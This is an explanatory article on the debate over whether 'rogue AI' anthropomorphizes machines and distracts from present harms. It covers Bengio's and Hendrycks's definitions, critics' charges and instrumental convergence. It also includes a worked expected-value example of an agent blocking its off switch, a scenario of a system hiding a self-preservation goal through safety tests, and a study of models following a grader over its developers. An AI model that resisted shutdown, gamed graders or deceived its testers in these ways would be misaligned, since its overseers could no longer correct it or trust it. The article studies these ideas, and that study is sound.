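# The criticism that "rogue AI" anthropomorphizes machines and diverts attention from present harms

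## What did "rogue AI" mean in 2023, and who objected to the term?

A rogue AI is an artificial-intelligence (AI) system that pursues goals against human interests and that people cannot steer or stop. Science-fiction writers have used the idea for generations. In the spring of 2023, several AI researchers defined it in writing as a category of risk and listed it alongside bioterrorism and industrial accidents as a way AI might cause a catastrophe. At the extreme, they warned of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

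Scholars of AI ethics, other AI researchers and journalists quickly objected to the term. They said it treats software as if it had a will, takes blame off the people who build the software, and draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026 over headlines about AI "going rogue". Some critics also think advanced AI could be dangerous, and people who use the category in their own work mostly accept that AI does harm now.

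### From a pause letter to a definition

The first of the year's documents, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), did not contain the word "rogue". The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they would not. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* reported an early count of over 1,100 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The total later reached 31,810.

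Early in the letter, the signatories ask whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, to automate all the jobs, to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The last two questions come closest to rogue AI, and official documents still often use "loss of control" instead of that term. But the signatories also ask for watermarks on synthetic material, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public institutions to cope with economic disruption, none of which depends on machines escaping human control.

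Two months later, on May 22, Bengio defined the term in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post on his website. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for his work on the methods behind current AI, so his views carried weight with people who would have ignored a non-expert. Under the post's Definition 1, an AI system is potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to much of humanity, with possible danger to whole societies, the human species or the biosphere.

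The word "could" in Bengio's definition means that a system qualifies if it is capable of the harm, even if it never hurts anyone. The definition doesn't require anger, ambition, malice or even a goal. Goals appear in Definition 2, which covers any intelligent entity that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them, possibly as steps toward goals that people gave it.

The argument then rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines (Hypothesis 1). The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because copies of it could pool their experience and read far faster than anyone can (Hypothesis 2). If both hold, somebody could build a superintelligent system, one smarter than humans in all areas, that pursues its own goals (Claim 1). Such a system would be potentially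 rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere (Claim 2). So a potentially rogue AI could exist as soon as people know the principles for building superintelligence (Claim 3).

Bengio concluded that people could build a rogue AI, but wrote that none yet existed. The quickest route he could see was someone building one on purpose in order to kill. He also saw less deliberate routes, in which an army or a company might give its systems more autonomy to beat a rival, without knowing how to keep their goals in line with human values. He urged designers never to give AI a survival instinct. In his opening paragraph, he acknowledged that some people saw the whole subject as a distraction from harms already occurring.

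*AI Safety Newsletter #8*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, summarized the post for lay readers and explained it by contrasting tools with agents. A person uses a tool, such as a toaster or a calculator, to carry out a task, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and works out for itself which actions to take, often over many steps. The chatbots of early 2023 had little agency, as Bengio noted, though programmers were already wrapping them in software that supplied some.

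On May 30 the same organization published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and brevity might make it easier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leaders of Meta had signed.

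The sentence is too short to explain how the extinction would happen, so someone worried about terrorists using an AI-designed virus could sign it as readily as someone worried about machines with their own goals. Many readers still took it as a warning about the machines. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the "immediate" risks of AI, which he also wanted addressed.

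### Four sources of risk, one of them inside the machine

In June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the fullest account of the category in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They identified four sources of catastrophic AI risk and matched each to a kind of cause.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Where the trouble starts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People who want to do damage | Terrorists use AI to design a deadly pathogen |
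| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition between companies or states | Rival armies hand decisions to automated weapons |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Mistakes and weak safety habits at a developer | A dangerous system leaks from the laboratory |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | The goals and behavior of the AI system itself | A system passes its safety tests while pursuing some other goal |

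Three of the scheme's four causes concern human conduct. Malicious use requires a malicious person, a race requires rivals, and an organizational accident requires an organization that has grown careless. Only the internal cause lies in the machine, although much of the later argument was about that one.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these causes "proximate", meaning nearest to the disaster, and a proximate cause usually has others behind it. In one of their scenarios, competition leads a research team to mistake more capable AI for safer AI, the team has less time to learn how to control what it is building, and the result is a powerful system that gets out of control. Only the last step is internal. The boundary is also unclear when someone deliberately makes a rogue AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues classify as malicious use. Their example is ChaosGPT, a project from the spring of 2023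 in which someone turned GPT-4 into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but could do little else.

They defined rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests", whereas Bengio defined them by the harm a system could do. In practice the two definitions overlap heavily, since Bengio also thought that goal-driven systems were the most likely to go rogue.

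The chapter on rogue AIs describes four mechanisms, some better supported than others. In proxy gaming, designers cannot measure what they want, so they give the system a measurable substitute, and the system achieves the substitute but not what they wanted. This had already happened by 2023. For example, OpenAI researchers had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets, and the agent circled among three targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. In goal drift, a system's goals change over time as it adapts to its surroundings. For the other two mechanisms, power-seeking and deception, the chapter combines small demonstrations with arguments about what more capable systems would do.

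Critics who say the "rogue AI" category rested on conjecture in 2023 are, to a fair extent, repeating what its proponents wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce their chapter on it as a discussion of "more speculative technical mechanisms" than those in the rest of the paper, describe the part on goal drift as the most speculative, and call their premises about power-seeking "plausible but not certain". How much weight to give such conjecture remained an open question.

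### Present harms

Critics contrast rogue AI with present harms, which AI systems and their users already cause. Their usual examples are wrongful arrests, discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, describes the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, a young African American man whom face-recognition software had wrongly matched to a suspect. Police in Georgia stopped him in November 2022 and arrested him on warrants for two thefts in New Orleans. Reid had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers in two states.

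Another example comes from the rogue-AI chapter itself, which shows that the two camps' concerns overlap. To illustrate proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that picked out patients in need of extra care. The software used patients' recent medical costs to estimate how sick they were. Because less money goes to the care of black patients than to white patients with the same needs, the program rated black patients as healthier than they were and identified fewer than half of those who should have received help. People would not normally call that program rogue, but it used a measurable target in place of the real one, the same type of fault that proponents fear in far more powerful systems.

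### The critics

AI-ethics scholars were the first to object, and they had particular reason to, since the March letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days, replying with their co-authors that the harms of AI come from people and corporations. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later made a broader case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024. They dismiss "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue" and ask lawmakers to look instead at problems such as deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and bias in housing and health care.

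Some machine-learning researchers objected on different grounds. The best known was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that at a press event in Paris that June he called the idea of a grave threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" and the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". A week or so later, in Toronto, he and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, arguing against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*).

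Journalists and columnists took up both lines of argument. Kenan Malik told Reid's story in his *Observer* column. On the day of the extinction statement, Sara Goudarzi (2023) contrasted "obvious effects" of AI, such as misinformation and bias, with "science fictionish possibilities" of systems that use human-like abilities for harmful purposes.

These critics share a target but disagree on other points, including regulation. LeCun told his Paris audience that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, and he opposed regulation meant to hold up research. Hanna and Bender want regulators to do more. Goudarzi suggested that if the builders of AI were as frightened as they claimed, it might be time to put the brakes on, which is roughly what the March letter had asked for.

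Not everyone chose between present harms and future risks. In June 2023 the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson joined Gebru in signing a statement on AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Nelson then quoted a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose members thought that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

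### Three charges

The objections come down to three charges, about motives, blame and attention.

Critics say that people who fear rogue AI read human drives into machines. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, such as intentions, feelings or motives, to something that is not human. To support this criticism, they have to show that the case for worrying about rogue AI depends on a human-like drive. Pointing out that "rogue" is a word for disobedient people isn't enough, because a sound argument can have a badly chosen name. Proponents answer that a system might seek power simply because power is useful for reaching almost any goal.

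One criticism is that talk of machines going rogue shifts responsibility from the people who build and use AI to the AI itself. This criticism doesn't depend on whether rogue AI is possible. To support it, a critic needs evidence that the public, courts or lawmakers hold a developer less responsible when they hear that its system "went rogue" than when they hear a plainer account of the same events.

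The crowding-out claim is that concern about rogue AI reduces the attention, money or law-making that present harms receive. Counting alarming headlines can't establish this, because the claim depends on what present harms would have received if nobody had been talking about rogue AI. That is hard to know, since a general rise in worry about AI could benefit both causes.

Critics often make several of these charges together. Malik's column was about the habit of blaming machines for human decisions, and the *Observer* ran it under a headline saying that "fantasy fears" were obscuring present abuses. But each charge can be true without the others. A system with no human motives might still escape control, and the company that released it too early might use the word "rogue" to avoid blame. The charge about blame would then hold even though the charge about motives failed. Or the word might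 be anthropomorphic without drawing attention away from present harms, if lawmakers alarmed by it passed rules that also protect people like Reid.

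## Does the idea of rogue AI assume that machines have human motives?

Some people who fear rogue AI do attribute human motives to machines. The main argument for the category doesn't depend on machines having such motives, but it does depend on other assumptions that critics can fairly question.

Yann LeCun gave the charge its best-known form. In 2023 he told reporters in Paris that people were projecting human nature onto machines. He had set out his reasoning in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The article argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans descend from social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence, on this view, is only the ability to gain knowledge and skills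 and apply them toward a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which built the drives to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. AI never went through natural selection, so the article concludes that it has no survival instinct and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence.

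LeCun was still making the argument in 2023. He told The Hub (2023), in an interview before the Munk debate, that people want to dominate or submit because they belong to a hierarchical social species, like baboons and chimpanzees and unlike orangutans. He told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider, that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans. As evidence, he told The Hub that the world's political leaders are not generally the smartest people. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which attributes the fear of a robot uprising partly to people mistaking "a Nietzschean will to power" for a feature of intelligence.

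A single clever species with no desire to rule is a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever machines will want to rule because clever people do. Some prominent people do infer machine motives from animal life. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine (2026) suggested that this view of evolution was skewed, and that the machine's desire frightens people in such stories, not its intelligence.

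LeCun and Zador also draw a stronger conclusion, that a machine that didn't evolve won't have a survival instinct. That doesn't follow, because evolution may not be the only way to acquire one. Bengio names three others in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023. Somebody could program a survival goal on purpose. Designers who built AI in the image of people would build in self-preservation along with other human traits. Or the goal could emerge because staying in operation helps a system do almost anything else. In the second case, the machine would have a human motive because people had copied that motive into it.

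Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the premise that AI escapes natural selection. Developers make more copies of the systems that perform best, so if deception or self-preservation improves performance, developers will spread those traits unintentionally. In one scenario the researchers describe, people copy charming AIs widely and then find them hard to give up. This is a fair point about how selection works, but it leaves open which traits would spread. Developers also discard systems that disobey or embarrass them, so selection could resemble dog breeding more than natural selection among baboons.

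### The argument from extinction and dependence

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the related assumption that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. They point to the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants. The four researchers know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction.

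They also reject the idea that evolution is a contest with a winner. Species depend on one another, and natural selection very often produces mutualism, in which each species benefits the other. When one species does destroy another, they write, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat. They then ask whether AI could do any of these things.

The essay argues that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. AI could do without people only if somebody had automated mining, shipping, chip factories, power plants and data center construction, and people could intervene at each of these "checkpoints." The essay adds that AI can't hunt anyone unless people give it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous even if the system were stupid. AI's effect on the climate,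 it says, depends on how many data centers people build and how they power them. The essay's argument about finite public attention is separate and doesn't concern motives.

The Devonian example works well against the idea of a natural hierarchy, but it is less comforting about machines. The plants had neither intelligence nor motives, yet they helped to kill most of the species on Earth. Max Tegmark made nearly the same point for the other side in his interview with The Hub. He said that when humans have driven species extinct, it has usually been a by-product, as when people cleared rainforest to make money and destroyed the animals that lived there. Bengio borrows a similar example from Stuart Russell, in which people are driving gorillas toward extinction without aiming to kill them.

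The case for reassurance rests on AI's dependence on people, which is a strong consideration. A system that runs on electricity from power stations staffed by people would stop if those people died, whatever its goals were. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that the essay underestimates a superintelligence. They see more promise in checkpoints that come before anyone builds one. Once a superintelligence exists, they argue, it could get resources without human assistance by making money on financial markets, shaping public opinion with persuasive posts, or impersonating people with deepfakes.

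Their reply depends largely on the definition of superintelligence, which includes persuasion along with every other ability. It also doesn't fully remove the machine's dependence on people, because a machine that pays or tricks engineers into running a power station still needs the engineers. Richards and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation, and recommend that governments and companies deal with it through AI literacy and technical defenses, much as they deal with phishing. But while dependence gives a system a reason to keep people alive, a system that can manipulate them could do so without leaving them in charge. The argument from dependence is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about loss of control.

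### Power as an instrumental goal

Proponents answer LeCun more directly by arguing that power is an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks as a means to another goal. Money is the usual human example. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same few things useful, such as power, resources and their own survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues grant that the phrase "power-seeking" makes people think of the power-hungry. They answer with an argument from international relations. If someone may attack you and you can't count on others to punish the attacker, it makes sense to gain power for your own protection, even if you don't crave power and only want to be left alone. But this example still starts from a wish to survive, which is one of the motives LeCun says machines lack.

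Russell's coffee example relies on fewer assumptions. Somebody tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that if it has been destroyed or turned off, so staying in operation is useful to it until the errand is done. Russell gave a more formal version in 2019, in a Facebook thread under LeCun's link to the *Terminator* article. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step, each action affects what happens next, and some outcomes earn a reward.

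In Russell's version, the agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch the agent off, with a probability that can be as small as you like, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. It follows mathematically from this model that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had included "no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

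Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for avoiding the seekers, but they learned to build shelters out of nearby objects. This is evidence that training can produce useful intermediate behavior that nobody rewarded directly. It is much weaker evidence that AI would seek power over people, since building a shelter in a simulated game doesn't threaten anyone.

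They then sum up the case for worrying about power-seeking in three premises:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. It is probably harder to build perfectly controlled agents than imperfectly controlled ones, and companies may still find the imperfect ones attractive to use.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

They write that if the premises are true, power-seeking AI could leave humanity disempowered. The first premise and most of the second are about what people want to build, how hard it is, and what they will put up with. Only the third is about how the machine behaves. The coffee argument gives the third premise some support, but it concerns an idealized system, while the premise is a prediction about real ones.

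Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect every system to seek power, because one with a simple, easily achieved goal would gain little from controlling its surroundings. They worry more about systems with ambitious goals and little supervision. They also deny that the risk depends on power-seeking. A system could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen proxy for its intended goal, or people could gradually hand over control without any machine trying to take it.

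### A worked example

Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, and the chance of that is 0.1. The system can also block the switch, which lowers its score by 0.02 because it takes time and effort. It compares its options by expected value, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it blocks the switch, it is sure to finish, and it gets 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A system that always takes the option with the higher expected value will block the switch. The calculation includes no fear of death or wish to dominate.

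Now suppose that the designers subtract 0.2 whenever the system interferes with the switch. Blocking is then worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, so the same system now allows the shutdown. In general, interference pays if

*p* × *V* > *c* + *k*

where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* is the value of the task, *c* is the cost of interfering and *k* is the penalty. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.1, so any penalty greater than 0.08 is enough.

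Small changes to the example can reverse the choice again.

| Version of the example | Allow shutdown | Prevent shutdown | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.98 | Prevent |
| Penalty of 0.2 for interfering | 0.90 | 0.78 | Allow |
| Same penalty, but the task is worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.78 | Prevent |
| Same penalty, but a method costing 0.05 avoids it | 0.90 | 0.95 | Prevent |
| No penalty, but a 0.1 chance that people fight back and stop the task | 0.90 | 0.88 | Allow |
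| No penalty, but people use the switch only when finishing would do harm worth −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Allow |

A penalty that was large enough for a task worth 1 is too small for a task worth 10, which is one reason to worry more about ambitious goals. The penalty also fails if the designers forget something, such as if they penalize a system for blocking the switch but not for distracting the person who would press it. In the Facebook thread, Richard Mallah objected that there are too many such caveats for anyone to write them all into a machine's objective.

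Zador's main objection corresponds to the table row in which people fight back. He accepted that attacking people could solve the coffee problem, but thought it an unnatural and risky solution because they would retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone unharmed. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's objection is a good reason to expect less violence from a machine, but it doesn't explain why the machine would accept shutdown if it could resist quietly with little effort or risk.

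The last row is based on Russell's idea that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead make them uncertain about what people want. A machine built this way can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that finishing the task may be a bad idea. The original example assumes that the shutdown carries no such information and only gets in the way of the task, and its result depends on that assumption as much as on any of the numbers.

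### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun understood the coffee argument but thought it irrelevant in practice. In the thread he wrote that a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish people would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. They would also have to be incompetent, he wrote, not to leave a way to add safeguards later. If those failed, he thought people could physically attack the machine or use a second machine built to stop it. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but no one has a reason to build such cars.

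Under this argument, unlike the one about baboons, a machine with a badly chosen objective might resist shutdown without any human drive. The argument depends on engineers not building such a machine. By the end of the thread, LeCun thought the remaining disagreement might be over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio, acting as a kind of moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

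The best test case is Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and he took this as evidence that people notice bad side effects and correct them. Russell took the same history as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Both readings are reasonable. The company did choose a bad objective, and it could fix the mistake because the software had no way to prevent the change. The example doesn't show whether people could correct a system capable of resisting.

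LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives, and he asked how else one could explain why orangutans don't dominate each other. But perhaps orangutans have little to gain from dominance because they live alone, which would fit the instrumental account well. In the worked example, too, the incentive to block the switch equals the gain from blocking it, 0.08. With different numbers, it could be tiny or overwhelming.

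Four years later LeCun was still relying on engineering to keep AI safe. He told The Hub that making AI safe was like making turbojets safe, and that people would build machines to be subservient, with no desire for domination. He said that if people couldn't make the machines safe, they wouldn't build them, just as the United States gave up on nuclear-powered rockets. He called current chatbots "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. He had a possible design in mind, but said "we haven't built" it and "we don't know if it works." In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a later talk, he again expects systems with built-in guardrails that make them safe by construction.

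Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sided with Bengio and Tegmark in *Munk AI debate*, his commentary on the event. He wrote that LeCun saw no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while LeCun's opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared the two positions to those of an outside observer, who might say that fires rarely spread through cities, and a fire chief, who has to think about them all the time. He also thought LeCun's proposed design would fail and produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people.

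In his FAQ, Bengio writes that a machine could understand perfectly well what people wanted and still not do it, and that more than ten years of research on giving machines the right objectives had produced little that reassured him. He was more hopeful about systems with no goals, which would only answer questions, but programmers could easily add a goal from outside, as they were already doing with chatbots. Human motives could matter when it comes to unplugging a dangerous machine because, as he points out, people who profit from it or depend on it might object.

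### Finding power useful and pursuing it

The worked example assumes a system that calculates the expected value of each action and always takes the action with the highest. It does not show that anyone has built such a system, or will. LeCun made a version of this objection in 2019, when he wrote that AI systems of the time optimized an objective during training and then carried out their task without regard to it. Bengio replied to a similar objection in his FAQ that systems with goals already existed, since reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, supplies a goal in the form of a reward. However, a system may not pursue that reward after training, and whether current models have goals of their own is a separate dispute.

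Philosophers have found a further gap in the argument, which would remain even if machines did have goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that gaining power would make an agent's goals more likely to be realized ("Goal Realization") from the claim that agents will in fact seek power ("Goal Pursuit"). Many writers argue for the first and assume the second follows. But agents usually have several goals, and they won't always sacrifice the rest for one. A person may well decline to ruin a colleague even if doing so would advance her career. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that a machine would care so little about disempowering humanity that it would do so to gain power.

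In the worked example, the penalty of 0.2 represents another goal. If a system gives enough weight to not interfering with people, it does not seek power even when power would be useful. The distinction therefore weakens the third premise of Hendrycks and colleagues more than it weakens the coffee argument, since Russell stipulated an agent with only one goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzes the idea using formal decision theory and finds at least some truth in it. He doubts that it predicts much, because people often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its ultimate goals. For example, money gives more power to an agent that needs to buy things but may give none to one that needs to be left alone. But Tarsney thinks the idea becomes more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute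 or nearly absolute power. This is awkward for both sides, because it suggests that the argument is more predictive for powerful systems, which people would prefer not to test, than for the modest ones they can study.

### Human analogies on both sides

Hendrycks and colleagues use many human examples, although their central argument doesn't need human motives. They write that rogue AIs could play countries off against one another as the conquistadors did. They say a machine that knows what is right but doesn't do it would be like a sociopath. They also describe people who first want money for what it buys and later want the money itself, to explain how an instrumental goal might become an end in itself for an AI system, a process they call intrinsification.

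The argument depends on some of these comparisons more than others. The conquistadors illustrate a method of gaining power, but the argument doesn't need them. The sociopath example shows that knowing a moral rule doesn't mean following it, and a chess program that had memorized a book of ethics would show this just as well. The comparison with money matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that receiving money activates the reward system in adult brains, and suggest that a machine trained by reward might develop in a similar way. They are reasoning from human psychology to machines, the kind of step LeCun warns against. Their inference may be right, but the coffee example doesn't support it.

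They also tell a story about a company whose new system passes every safety test while secretly having an "intrinsic goal of self-preservation". In the story, they never explain where the goal came from. A goal of finishing some long task would have worked equally well in the plot and been closer to their own argument. Readers who met the idea of rogue AI through such stories could understandably think that it depended on machines fearing death.

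Richards and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They write that a superintelligence would presumably recognize its dependence on people and "seek to preserve humanity", because people are as important to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to human life. A machine would do that only if it tended to protect its own existence. If that tendency is an instinct, they have given the machine the instinct that LeCun and Zador say AI never evolved. If it is instrumental, and the machine protects people because it needs them to reach its other goals, they have accepted the reasoning behind the coffee example but drawn a more optimistic conclusion from it.

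The optimistic conclusion also depends on machines continuing to need people. A machine that protected people only because they kept the power stations running would have no reason to do so once machines could run them. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that, with a fully automated economy, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous, though in 2023 they thought such an economy was a long way off.

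## Can a system without beliefs or wants of its own go rogue?

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a more basic objection than LeCun, who thinks people will decide what machines want. They doubt that a language model understands anything. In Scientific American they write that chatbots produce fluent text with "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason". They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer every question with a stock phrase. People phrase a prompt as a question, read the output as an answer, and supply the understanding themselves. If they are right, a chatbot can't go rogue because it has no mind.

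The claim about reasoning has not held up. When Bender and Hanna wrote, they had reason to complain that nobody could test OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI wouldn't disclose the data. Finding a security flaw that nobody has found before avoids this problem, because a model has no published description to copy and couldn't succeed by answering at random. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had discovered and exploited such a flaw in another company's software, and that it had told the maker.

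Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review studies in which models reasoned less robustly than people and had trouble applying what they had learned to new problems. They conclude that the evidence for human-like reasoning is insufficient. This claim is much narrower than Bender and Hanna's, since a system could reason well even if it did so unevenly and unlike a human.

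The claim about understanding holds up better. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller defended it with a thought experiment about a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people. The octopus learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the pair. The impersonation fails when a good reply depends on connecting words to things the octopus has never observed. A model that finds a flaw in software does not refute this argument, because program code is itself form, and the model might succeed by mastering form alone.

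Not everyone accepts the theory of meaning behind the story. On some rival accounts, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which are what a language model learns. Freire and colleagues also describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model's play changed. Freire and colleagues don't think such findings show that a model understands anything in the human sense, so a critic can still reasonably deny that it does.

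But it doesn't follow that rogue AI is a "fantasy". If the octopus tells one of the castaways to eat poisonous berries and she does, she will be poisoned whether or not the octopus knows what a berry is.

### Feeling, wanting and behaving as if

People may understand the claim that an AI system has "gone rogue" in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence. They may think the system has feelings such as resentment, that it has beliefs and wants of its own, or only that it behaves as if it were aiming at something nobody asked for.

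Few experts would defend the reading that involves feeling. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 70 percent chance that one would exist by 2100. These results don't affect the 2023 category, which doesn't require feeling.

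People see beliefs and wants almost anywhere, so it is hard to tell whether a system has them. In a classic psychology experiment, viewers watched an animation of a few simple shapes moving and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. The fact that a modern chatbot seems to want things is therefore weak evidence that it does. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that chatbots want things, although they report one philosopher's argument that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense.

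The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid this dispute. He described an "intentional stance," in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In his example of a chess program, it's more practical to predict the next move by supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing what happens in its circuits. Making that supposition doesn't require any opinion about the program's inner life.

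In the same spirit, Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for an artificial system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and limits "remain grounded in human design and use". The term lets people say that a system acts without implying that it has motives or deserves blame. It is less helpful for the case in dispute, in which a system pursues something other than the goal people specified. If "grounded" means only that human choices produced the objective, a runaway system is also an agentic tool, because people trained it. If it means that people approved the objective, a system could stop being an agentic tool by generalizing badly from its training.

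The 2023 definitions require only that a system act as if it had goals. A system that reliably acts as if it were pursuing a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it has beliefs. But attributing a goal to a system is useful only if the goal helps predict what the system will do, since someone can invent a goal to fit any surprising event afterwards.

### Does a goal predict anything?

The test is whether describing a system by its goal predicts what it will do in a new setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to OpenAI's models, focusing on the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

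To separate them, the researchers had to make the grader and the developers disagree. A capable model may recognize a test if the disagreement is stated in the prompt, and respond to that instead. So they trained copies of the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and the users preferred an equally good alternative, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might simply have imitated it.

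The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured a gap:

*gap* = *R*(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − *R*(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*)

Here *f* is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and *R* is how often it appears. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. For most comparisons the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't fall or rise much further.

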